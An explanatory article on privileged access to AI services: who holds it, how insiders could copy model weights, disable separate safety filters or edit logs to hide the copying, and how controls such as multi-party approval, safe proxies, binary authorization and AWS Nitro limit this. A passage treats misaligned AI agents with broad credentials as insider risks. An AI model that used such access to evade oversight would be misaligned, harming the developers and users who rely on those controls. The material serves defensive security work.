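# Privileged access to AI infrastructure and how it is limited

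## What privileged access to an AI system is

Privileged access to an AI system is the ability to act on the system without going through the interface that ordinary users must use. Most people who use a large language model send text to a company's servers and get text back. The interface is the limited set of requests that those servers accept, and it hides the rest of the system from users. Operators, the people and programs that run and maintain the service, can reach the computers, the records of what users typed, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's involvement.

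Most of the harm that privileged access makes possible is familiar. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list three kinds of security violation: someone reads information without authority, changes it without authority, or stops authorized people from using it. They add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which they call the biggest complication. In an AI service, these violations are leaked conversations and stolen weights, a model that someone has secretly altered, and an outage. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put more weight on a harm that the 1975 list mentions only in passing, as unauthorized use of a proprietary program. People inside an AI company could use an unreleased model for cyberattacks or weapons work without stealing anything.

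### One request, from the application to the hardware

Suppose someone pastes a draft lease into a company's contract assistant and asks whether the deposit clause is normal. Before passing the question to the model, the application adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that fix the model's role and the topics it should decline. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) shows an early version of this technique for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The application's code inserts each question into a template of sample questions and answers, which steer the model to answer questions about mathematics and decline the rest. Someone who can edit such a prompt or template can change the assistant for all its users at once without their seeing the edit, and can usually also read what users submit, including the lease.

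The application then calls the developer's application programming interface (API), the entry point for other software. In a design from Google Cloud's guide to networking for AI inference (running a trained model), a load balancer reads the model's name in each request and forwards the request to a pool of machines that serve that model. Small services have the same parts. At BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, a web application handles login, a gateway routes requests and tracks usage, and six desktop Macs run the models. An operator of the gateway could lift a customer's limits, send requests for one model to another, or edit the usage records.

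Safety filters come next, though some services also run them after the model has answered. Shevlane describes a modular form in which a separate model classifies what the language model writes and blocks certain kinds of statement. Because this filter is separate, an operator who controls the service's configuration could turn it off and leave the language model running as before. Developers also train refusals into the model's weights, and changing the configuration does not remove those. But according to Delaney and colleagues, insiders may use or develop "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public product's safety filters.

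The inference server is the program that loads the weights into the AI chips' memory and computes the answer. Ordinary chips compute on unencrypted data, so the server holds both prompts and weights in readable form. An operator with full control of it could read prompts and answers, copy the weights, or replace them with altered ones. Other copies of the weights may be stored in less guarded places. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI from states, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected to shrink.

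A large service runs on thousands of machines, and a cluster scheduler assigns programs to machines and starts and stops those programs. HU Berlin's *Architecture*, the documentation of a model service at Humboldt University in Berlin, describes a small-scale example of control over this layer. Users' requests go only through a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the models. A management program on the host machine is outside that path and controls every long-running component, including the proxy, the database and the monitoring. Someone in charge of it could replace a filter or stop the monitoring without sending a request through the proxy. The university has made the management program reachable only from the host machine, so access to it depends on who can log in to that machine.

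All these programs run on an operating system, whose administrator can ordinarily read every program's files and memory and change the machine's logs. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why, using the simplest possible computer. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address that the running program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. The hardware checks each memory reference against the register. A single bit in the processor marks whether the running program may change the register, and only one program, the supervisor, runs with that bit on. Ordinary programs therefore cannot access one another's memory, but whoever controls the supervisor can change the register and access all of it. Modern operating systems use more elaborate versions of this scheme, and whoever controls them still has that access. A hypervisor applies the scheme one level below the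 operating system, dividing a physical machine among several operating systems so that a cloud company can rent out the parts. The cloud company's administrators can then read a tenant's memory, unless confidential computing, a form of hardware protection, prevents it.

Firmware is the software on the circuit boards that starts the machine before any operating system loads. Someone who can replace it could change what loads next, which would make every check at higher levels unreliable. Google Cloud's June 2024 overview of its infrastructure security describes a defence in which a custom chip helps give each server an identity, and only machines running the intended firmware and software can obtain credentials for the production network. At the lowest level, a technician could remove a drive, swap a component or cut the power. To guard against this, the overview lists biometric checks, metal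 detectors, cameras and a rule that staff shred any retired drive that fails the erasure process. The overview is Google's own account and includes no outside test of how well these controls work.

Whoever controls a lower layer generally also controls the layers above it. Encryption is the main exception. Google encrypts data before writing it to disk, so a technician who steals a drive cannot read the data without the key.

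Logs provide less protection than they seem to. Saltzer and Schroeder consider recording break-ins instead of preventing them, and compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. In a computer, they point out, a clever attacker can undo the damage. An operator who can both copy the weights and edit the record of who read them can therefore hide the copying.

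### Who holds it

Companies divide the work differently, but the following kinds of operator exist at most large AI services.

| Operator | The work | What the work brings within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's researchers | Training, adjusting and testing models | Weights, training code, versions without safety filters |
| Reliability engineers | Keeping the service up and repairing faults | Inference servers, scheduler, operating systems, logs |
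| Security staff | Watching for misuse and setting access rules | Logs, permission lists, credentials |
| The cloud provider's staff | Running the machines that the developer rents | Hypervisor, firmware, storage, network |
| Data-centre technicians | Installing, replacing and destroying equipment | The hardware itself |
| AI agents | Writing and reviewing code, running experiments, monitoring | Whatever their credentials permit |

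Outsiders know little about how many people fall into each row. In their guide, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report approximate counts to regulators by type of access: sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose), and reaching its weights. The counts would include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, and would list separately those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. The proposal would keep these figures out of public summaries, because details of a company's defences could help a malicious employee.

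AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, are the newest holders of privileged access. Companies that want models to automate AI research must give them extensive access to codebases, training infrastructure and computing power. Delaney and colleagues note that this access also increases the damage a misbehaving model could do. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that government agencies should treat such models as insiders, a term that in official American usage already includes people who cause harm unwittingly.

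### Three principles from the 1970s

The principles for limiting privileged access come from the era of time-sharing, when many people worked at terminals connected to one computer. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces Saltzer and Schroeder's list of eight principles to Saltzer's experience with Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put significant effort into security. Two of the eight directly concern operators.

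Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The main reason is to limit the harm that a mistake or a stolen password can do. The rule also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have caused any given misuse. In an AI service, an engineer who wants to know why answers have become slow needs timings and error counts, but not the text of the lease, let alone the weights. The same rule applies to programs. Google's overview gives the example of Gmail, which must fetch a user's contacts from another service. With only a general permission, Gmail could request anyone's contacts at any time. Google therefore uses a short-lived ticket that proves which user the request is for, and the contacts service returns only that person's data. A chat application could fetch saved conversations in the same way.

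Applied to staff, least privilege mostly means giving fewer people access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of weights and notes that the RAND Corporation's 2024 report on securing weights prioritizes reducing the number of people with access. The agenda also calls for more compartmentalization of information, but does not measure the benefit. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, though she does not measure the loss.

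Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, provided that different people hold the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the point to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973, and give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. With the keys held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. For a model's weights, the rule could require a second authorized engineer to approve any copy that leaves the storage system. Engineers call this multi-party authorization. Its opposite is unilateral access, which one person can use without anyone else's approval. The rule gives no protection against two people who collude, and little against an approver who does not read the request.

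*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report to the United States Air Force, introduced the reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious. The monitor checks each attempt by a user or program to reach a file, device or other program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted actions in the cells. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

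Anderson uses a Honeywell computer of the day to show how hard these demands are to meet. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always in force. User programs had to call on the operating system for essential tasks such as input and output, and the operating system did most of its work with the check suspended. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

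An AI developer might build a reference monitor around its store of weights. The table would allow the inference server to load a model and a researcher to send the model requests, but would allow nobody to download the file. If a reliability engineer can still log in to the host machine and read the file from its disk, the developer has repeated the Honeywell mistake. The reverse proxy in Berlin likewise checks all access by users but none by the management program. Saltzer and Schroeder's version of the rule, complete mediation, addresses this gap by requiring a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when operators do much of their work. The size requirement is even harder to meet today, because the kernel of a modern operating system alone is much larger than the Honeywell software. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most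 useful as warnings rather than absolute rules, so if a design breaks one, someone should find out whether it matters.

### Why developers serve models through an interface

A developer could avoid much of this apparatus by publishing the model's weights and letting people run it themselves. Shevlane's chapter gives the main safety argument for keeping the weights private and offering "structured access" instead. A model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool they can use. An interface lets people use the tool without getting the file. The developer can then set rules on who uses the model and for what, and can stop users from removing those rules by retraining or rebuilding the model.

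In Shevlane's view, selective publication cannot separate good uses of a model from bad ones, because any disclosure that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers released the model without the final code it needed to generate text, so it worked only for users who could fill the gap, and those who found substitute code online had the full model. Developers also cannot take back a published model, and recipients can pass the file on. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cap the number of requests, block users who misuse it and withdraw an ability that later proves dangerous.

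One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its advocates suppose, since it lets each person use the technology without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Both replies concern the developer as an institution. A law can constrain the company's policy on who may use a model, but an engineer might still ignore that policy and copy the weights. Structured access makes this risk more important, because a model that anyone can download has no secret weights to steal.

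Anderson's panel had reached the same point in 1972. It thought a secure system was feasible on existing machines if users could only submit queries and never run their own programs, roughly as chatbot users do today. The risk then moved to the people behind the query system, any of whom could plant a hidden way around the controls. The panel concluded that everyone who designed the query system, or who designed or maintained the operating system beneath it, must hold a clearance and be "of the highest reliability". Users of an AI service can still attack it in some ways, such as by training an imitation on the model's answers, and an outsider may take over an operator's account. But the direct way to reach the weights is through the operators, and developers do not claim to have closed it off. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which said that defending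 against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what the company had so far achieved.

There are four views on how far to trust people with privileged access and what should replace that trust. One is that staff should act only through approved tools, such as safe proxies, which run a restricted set of commands for an operator after checking and recording each one. A more radical view is that companies should remove staff access altogether and rely on confidential computing to keep out even administrators. Defenders of broad access for researchers reply that AI research depends on working directly with models, and they would protect the most valuable assets and leave the rest open. Those who worry most about theft by governments would isolate the model weights, up to the highest of RAND's five security levels. Supporters of these views disagree about who would repair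 a system that nobody can log in to, and whether hardware and outside inspectors deserve the trust that staff would lose. They also disagree about which controls work against real insiders and intruders, and whether an AI agent that does an operator's work should have an operator's access.

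## The case for letting staff act only through approved tools

Google engineers have described in a talk, a book and company documents how a large company can get its work done without normally giving staff direct access to its machines. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) sets out a rule for production, the machines and services that users depend on. Every change must be "made by automation", "prevalidated by software" or made through an "audited break-glass mechanism", a recorded emergency route around the normal controls. People still decide what should change, but outside emergencies they can no longer make the change by logging in to a machine and typing whatever they like.

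Both speakers worked as reliability engineers, and their examples are outages that such engineers cause. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster (a group of machines) that currently has no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts down the service in a busy one. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data and reboot some servers. A mistake makes the script match every machine, nobody has reviewed it, and nothing slows it down. The third involves an engineer who wants to do damage, or an attacker with an engineer's password. The proposed tools address both accidents and malice, which helps with adoption. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book, advises security teams to give both reasons when they ask colleagues to accept careful auditing.

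Automation comes first in the rule, and it is limited too. Each automated system gets only the permissions its job requires. Before it makes a change, it calls a safety-check service, which can block it from stopping a service that still has users or rebooting much of the fleet at once. A rate limiter spreads each change out over time, so that a bad one reaches only part of production before someone notices. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation also makes mistakes, but they argue that a company has to correct an automated mistake only once, while teams change all the time and newcomers can repeat old errors.

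### The path of one risky command

Google uses safe proxies for work that nobody has automated. Its case study of them describes the Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools on an engineer's behalf. To delete a service's old files, for example, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it, and the command goes to the proxy instead of the machine that holds the files. That machine refuses direct administrative connections except in emergencies.

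The proxy then looks up its policy, a short file that lists which groups may run which tools and whose approval they need. If the engineer is not in a permitted group, the proxy rejects the request. Deletion is risky, so the policy also requires multi-party authorization, and the proxy holds the command until a second person responds. In the version that Czapiński and Wolafka present, a separate approval service notifies the people who may approve. After one of them reads and approves the request, the proxy runs the command and returns the output to the engineer. It also logs the request and the checks, so that an investigator can later see who did what, when and why.

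Google's worked example of a command that needs approval is one that stops a running program. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* gives deletion as another example, and describes harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a service uses, as not needing approval. Someone who takes over an engineer's account can therefore run only harmless commands without another person's approval. The proxy can also limit how fast anyone reads user data, which slows bulk copying. In an AI service, a proxy might offer commands to restart an inference server or read its error counts, but none to copy the model weights.

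A proxy blocks only what its policy forbids. Google's published sample policy lets an administrator run the cluster-management tool with any parameters once someone from a group of leads has approved. That rules out very little, so the protection depends almost entirely on the lead understanding the command. A stricter policy would list the permitted commands, but someone would have to think of them in advance.

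Google's case study describes other drawbacks. Proxies cost money to maintain, and if the proxy or something it depends on fails, work stops, so Google runs several copies. Engineers may resent losing their direct connection. The proxy is also a central machine that an attacker would like to control. Google responds that the proxy carries out each request under the caller's identity and has no powerful role of its own. How much this helps depends on whether the machines behind the proxy can verify the caller's identity independently.

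### Narrow interfaces and temporary access

The older way to administer a server is through SSH, a program that gives a remote user a shell, where they can type any command their account has permission to run. Barrett and colleagues give the routine example of sending a new configuration file to a set of web servers. Automation that logs in over SSH can deliver the file, but it can also stop the web server permanently, start a different program in its place and read any data the server can read. Anyone who steals the automation's credentials can do the same on every server.

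A narrow interface gives staff only the access a task requires. For example, a short program on each server can accept a configuration file, check that it makes sense and restart the web server, but do nothing else. An attacker could still send a harmful configuration through it, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that a separate system sign each file. Someone who takes over the delivery system then cannot also write the files it delivers. Narrow interfaces also improve the logs, because an entry naming the exact file someone sent is far more useful to an investigator than one showing that someone opened a session.

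Google gave up SSH in stages. It first logged every session centrally and fed the commands to software that looks for malicious behaviour, but Google Cloud describes such detection as "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion". It then removed shell access to production for most staff. Google prefers narrow interfaces and gave them to teams with predictable work, while teams that could not predict which commands they would need got safe proxies. In an unexpected failure, teams using these proxies can still run an unlisted debugging command if another authorized person approves it.

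Some tasks need broader powers than a proxy offers, so Google grants temporary access for them. An engineer is normally only an "eligible" member of the group that runs a service, which gives them none of the group's powers. To get those powers, the engineer must give a reason and get another person's approval. Active membership then lasts for a limited time, typically less than a day, so someone who steals the account between grants cannot use the group's powers.

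Staff can give their reason for access in a form that software can check, rather than only as free text. Barrett and colleagues describe structured justifications, such as a ticket number that software can look up. If a support worker cites a ticket to open a customer's payment details, the software can check that the same customer opened the ticket. For its more sensitive services, Google requires a reference to an ongoing production emergency.

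Google calls this set of controls No Persons, or NoPe. It combines safe proxies, multi-party authorization, temporary access and regular audits of who asked for access. Teams can apply each part more or less strictly, depending on how sensitive and how ready a service is. The strictest version covers what Google calls foundational services, such as those that manage identities and permissions for everything else. Nobody has unilateral access to these services, even in an emergency, with one exception for lockouts. A security team audits every grant of access to them, partly to find out which missing tool made the grant necessary.

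Google Cloud last updated this account in June 2024 and notes in it that individual services may need more time to adopt the newest controls, so the strictest version does not apply to all of Google. Two later publications suggest that Google still uses this design. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, November 2025) describes the company's checks on software in much the same terms, and *AI in SRE*, a 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, extends on-demand permissions and safety checks to AI agents. Google wrote all of these accounts itself, and none reports an outside test.

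### Fourteen engineers and 1,400

Czapiński and Wolafka use a calculation to argue that trust in individual engineers fails as a company grows. They assume that a service needs two engineers on call at a time and that each engineer should be on call a third of the time, so the service needs six engineers. Adding one spare makes seven, and staffing two sites doubles that to 14. A company with 100 such services then has 1,400 engineers with potentially dangerous access.

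Now suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance that one engineer avoids such a mistake is 0.999, and the chance that all *n* engineers avoid it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one major outage is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.001

For 14 engineers, P is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.39%. For 1,400 it is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75.4%. The speakers give these as "less than 1.4%" and "more than 75%".

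Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the engineers' mistakes are independent. The figure for the small team holds without that assumption, because the chance that at least one engineer makes a mistake cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, here 14 × 0.1%, or 1.4%. For 1,400 engineers the sum is 140%, which sets no limit, so the 75% does depend on independence. Real mistakes often have common causes, such as an error in the instructions everyone follows. In the extreme case, where a single cause leads either all the engineers or none of them to make a mistake, the chance of an outage stays at 0.1% however many people the company employs. The expected number of mistakes among 1,400 engineers is 1.4 whether or not the mistakes are independent.

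The example shows that a risk too small to notice in one team can become likely across a company, and this holds for a wide range of starting figures. It does not estimate how often Google's engineers cause outages, because the 0.1% is also an assumption and has no time period attached.

It also gives a rough way to compare remedies. If a second approver caught half of all serious mistakes, p would fall to 0.05%, and the chance for 1,400 engineers would still be about 50%. If the company instead cut the number of people with dangerous access to 14, the chance would be under 1.4%. On these figures, restricting direct access reduces the risk far more than adding a moderately attentive approver, although a real company would do both.

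### How many outages the tools would have prevented

The talk includes one estimate based on actual records. Google's engineers defined which kinds of outage Zero Touch Prod was meant to address, then examined a sample of post-mortems, the reports staff write after an outage. They extrapolated to all post-mortems and concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. The speakers say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, but give no figures.

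The figure comes from one company and depends on judgments about what would have happened if a tool had existed at the time. The slides give neither the sample size nor the criteria, and they combine outages that the tools would have prevented with those they would only have made milder. The later book repeats the number as a share of "all Google-evaluated outages", which sounds broader than the talk's "in scope". The figure is evidence that the tools would have helped with a noticeable minority of outages at Google, but it doesn't measure how often they would stop a thief.

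An approved tool can also cause an outage. In May 2024, Google deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when operators used an internal tool to set up the cloud. They followed the company's control protocols but left one field blank. The software filled in a one-year term, a default that nobody knew about, and deleted the cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because the software notified customers only of deletions they had requested. TechSpot reported that the fund was not back online until 15 May, almost two weeks after the failure.

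A second approver would probably not have caught this, because the danger came from a default that no one knew about at the time. As Czapiński and Wolafka would recommend, Google fully automated the task and corrected the behaviour that scheduled the deletion. The automation had replaced the tool in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the term that the old tool had set was still running. After the incident, staff searched the database and reviewed every private cloud by hand to make sure no others were at risk.

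### Why controlling logins is not enough

An engineer who cannot log in to a server may still be able to change the program that runs on it. If one person could install an altered version of an AI company's inference server without review, that version could store users' prompts where the person could read them, and login controls would show nothing unusual. Google (2019), which presents the company's answer to this problem, distinguishes between staff who sometimes need user data for their work and services that access it programmatically. The company's definition of insider risk covers both malicious employees and attackers using an employee's stolen credentials.

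Google checks the programs that run on Borg, its cluster scheduler, through a process called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how it works. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer must approve it. A build system that the engineers cannot interfere with then turns the approved code into a binary, which is the form of the program that a machine runs. The build system also signs a certificate that records which source code it used and a fingerprint of the binary. If anyone alters the binary afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the certificate.

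When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg compares the certificate with a policy that the service's owners have written. Only a program that passes receives the credentials it needs to prove its identity to databases and other services. An unreviewed program therefore cannot start under an identity that has access to user data, even if the person starting it is allowed to deploy software. Settings go through the same review as code, because a changed setting can do as much harm. Changes to the policy also go through this review, because an engineer could otherwise relax the policy.

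A separate process checks running programs against the current policies at least once a day, partly to find any that someone started through the emergency override. Developers who use the override must give a justification, and BAB alerts the central security team and the service's owners.

BAB does not control everything an engineer can do to a service. Czapiński and Wolafka note that one engineer could still shut the service down, or bring back an older version that passed review but has a known security flaw. Google needs the proxies to control those actions. Outside code is another gap, since Google often lacks the same review for each change that external developers make to software it uses. BAB's reach is still very wide, as Google launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin. They also say that Google at first only reported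 violations, and its operations staff spent their time fixing problems that enforcement would have prevented, so new projects now usually start with the rules in force.

Review before deployment takes time. According to Google Cloud, BAB works well for mature products but "might reduce velocity during early stages of new systems development". It might also slow experiments that use no sensitive data, so some programs must always run without it. Google runs unprotected programs on separate development machines, where one that goes wrong can harm only the other programs there. An alternative is a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, but this can cut efficiency by a double-digit percentage.

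Much AI research is early-stage work of this kind. A researcher might change and rerun an experiment many times a day. Google Cloud says that iterative development of machine-learning code does not lend itself to human review before deployment and that other controls compensate, but does not describe them. Google's arrangement for unreviewed experiments works well when they involve nothing sensitive, but an experiment on an advanced model may need the model's weights. The strongest version of the approved-tools view therefore suits the running of a customer service better than the research that produces the model.

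### When approval becomes routine

Multi-party authorization depends on the second person being willing to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. If the culture does not let people say no, they write, the system "is of little value". They suggest letting approvers report a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent auditor review some approvals.

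Audits can also become a formality, and staff can start using the emergency route every day. At Google, an engineer's own team usually reviews emergency access, because close colleagues can tell when someone keeps opening a resource the job does not require. A central group looks for outside attackers, who may move between teams and leave only a few odd traces in each.

Requiring two approvals also gives less protection if one attacker controls both machines used to approve. Barrett and colleagues note that the people involved generally use similar, centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into many. They propose that anyone requesting a very risky operation confirm it on a specially secured phone. This helps against compromised workstations but doesn't stop a dishonest employee, so they recommend also requiring a colleague's approval, though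 collusion would defeat both safeguards.

AI may make careless review more common. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that engineering organizations hope to quadruple the number of code changes they produce with AI, and warn that reading four to ten times as much code line by line "leads to reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping". They propose that people review designs and policies instead, and that the AI system that writes the code be kept separate from the one that tests or reviews it. This could be a sensible response to the workload, but BAB's protection depends on a second engineer having examined the code. If that engineer has read only the design, a certificate that the code passed review is weaker evidence that nobody inserted harmful code.

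Another recent proposal, *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), would ask for approval less often. Software would assess the risk of each action and require more evidence only when something looks wrong. In the paper's example, an administrator logs in as usual but uses another window to look up things about the system that any experienced employee would know, then starts a rapid series of risky operations. The software halts the operations and prompts the administrator to touch a physical security key. Fixed rules would still set minimum requirements, which might include a manager's approval for a bulk export of data. The security key check would stop a remote attacker with a stolen password, but not a real administrator who intended harm.

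Google has not finished this system. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper aspirational. It also quotes a commenter who objects that "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." The objection is serious for privileged access, because an engineer can read a proxy's policy and work out what it will allow, which is much harder when access depends on a model's estimate of risk.

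### The access that remains

Google had advantages that other companies may lack. Google Cloud says that BAB was easier to adopt because most teams already used the same systems for storing, building and deploying code, and because code review was already a habit. In the conference talk *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, Rami, a security engineer who had worked at the design-software company Figma, calls Google's approach a good idea. But he says that engineers commonly need to work directly in production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes, because their procedures developed that way.

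Even Google has not removed direct access completely. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still use a shell, with another person's approval, when a fault is too complex to investigate through a proxy. Google logs complete transcripts of these sessions. Barrett and colleagues caution that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many recording tools, and that even a full transcript can be hard to follow.

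Google Cloud explains that reliability teams need enough power to maintain their services, so "complete access removal might not be a viable strategy". Beekley (2022) similarly argues in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that automated changes are typically fast and secure but cannot address every use case, especially during an incident, and that an engineer with access to production can handle the remaining cases.

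## The case for removing staff access altogether

Google keeps an emergency way into its machines because its tools cannot handle every fault. Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have built servers without one. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, gives the main argument for this choice. It describes the servers that handle requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs when the model needed is too large to run on the device. In an ordinary cloud service, administrators can usually open a remote shell during an outage. The company can control who opens one and when, but Apple considers it "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on this access while someone is using it.

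Apple says an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may accidentally copy users' private data. It also says ransomware gangs routinely try to steal administrators' credentials, because whoever has them can use the emergency route to take users' data.

Google has a second person approve such sessions beforehand and keeps a transcript for review afterwards. The approver cannot know everything the engineer will type, and although the transcript may later show that the engineer read private conversations, nobody can undo that. Apple's argument is therefore strongest for information whose leak is irreversible, such as conversations or model weights. The paper gives no figures on how often emergency logins have exposed data, so it does not show how much risk a company would avoid by removing them.

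AWS adds that running its services through automation and narrow interfaces protects customers' content from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". Staff who cannot read a customer's data cannot hand it to a blackmailer or to a government that demands it. However, a government might still order the company to release altered software.

### A server without a login

AWS launched the Nitro System in 2017 to stop its own administrators from using the hypervisor to read the memory of customers' virtual machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes its main components. Separate circuit boards called Nitro cards handle storage and networking. A stripped-down hypervisor, with no shell or SSH, divides the processor and memory among customers. A security chip guards against unauthorized changes to the firmware.

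Staff who maintain a Nitro server can only send it commands from a limited set. AWS says that it authenticates, authorizes and logs every command, and that none gives access to customers' data. The security company NCC Group has reviewed these controls. According to the German edition of its report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), an administrator needs a digital token that covers only particular servers and soon expires, and the server checks the administrator's permission before it acts. Quotas limit how many servers one person can affect, and a dedicated log records every attempt, including failed ones. A malicious administrator could presumably still disrupt some machines with the permitted commands, but AWS chose a design in which such misuse would do about as much harm as a minor hardware fault, which a large cloud has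 to cope with anyway.

Google's safe proxies can run a command that nobody listed in advance if a second person approves it. A Nitro server has no program that would accept such a command, even with approval. AWS admits that its staff therefore cannot debug some rare faults in place.

According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components also never open outbound connections during normal operation. The hypervisor has no networking software and waits for commands from a separate controller, which waits for commands from AWS's management service. Logs and performance figures leave the server only when the management service requests them. Malicious software often has to contact its operator to receive instructions or deliver stolen data. Because healthy Nitro components never open outbound connections, AWS can treat any attempt to do so as a sign of a bug or a break-in, whatever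 the destination.

This rule applies only to Nitro's own components. Customers control how their own virtual machines connect to the internet, so the rule would not stop an engineer at an AI developer from sending weights out of a rented machine.

### What a review and a proof have established

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's design, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced the result in May. The reviewers considered seven claims. Three are that AWS employees cannot log in to a server, cannot reach customers' content on a server's own storage or on encrypted volumes, and cannot reach encrypted data that crosses the network. Three more are that the administrative commands cannot reach customers' content, always require authentication and authorization, and always leave a record. The seventh is that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install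 directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. Liguori, an AWS vice-president, quotes their finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise [AWS] security claims" in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. The sentence he quotes begins with an important qualification, "As a matter of design".

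The reviewers interviewed Nitro's engineers, including the lead developer, and read documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built any component. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security. Redford and Kuan say they cannot vouch that what AWS told them is accurate or that the finished system matches the design. If an engineer had forgotten to remove a debugging port and the documents did not mention it, the review would probably have missed it. The report is good evidence that informed outsiders found no security gap in the design AWS described in early 2023, but it is weak evidence about any particular server.

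AWS has since tried to prove mathematically that one part of the software works. Mulligan (2025) introduces this part in *Nitro Isolation Engine* as a small program that sits beneath the hypervisor and separates it from customers' virtual machines. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that no other component mediates access to customers' data. The engine is close to the reference monitor that Anderson's panel described in 1972.

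Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs. The three main properties they prove include functional correctness and integrity. Functional correctness means that each verified operation does what the specification says, and the proof also rules out crashes, memory errors and operations that never finish. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves another's private data unchanged.

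Confidentiality is harder to define, since it concerns what someone could work out from watching the system. Write *s* ~ *t* if an observer outside a virtual machine cannot tell state *s* of the server from state *t*, even though the virtual machine's private data may differ between them. In simplified form, the proof shows for each verified operation that:

if *s* ~ *t*, then step(*s*) ~ step(*t*)

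Here step(*s*) is the state after the operation. Two states that look the same to the observer at the start still look the same after any sequence of these operations, so the observer learns nothing about the private data. The specification exempts information that a virtual machine may deliberately release.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues say it covers the operations that create and manage virtual machines, control their power and handle some kinds of error. They still have to verify the component that delivers interrupts and the management of PCI devices, which plug into a server's main internal connection. AI chips usually connect to a server as PCI devices, so this gap would matter for many AI services. The engine is also available only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor.

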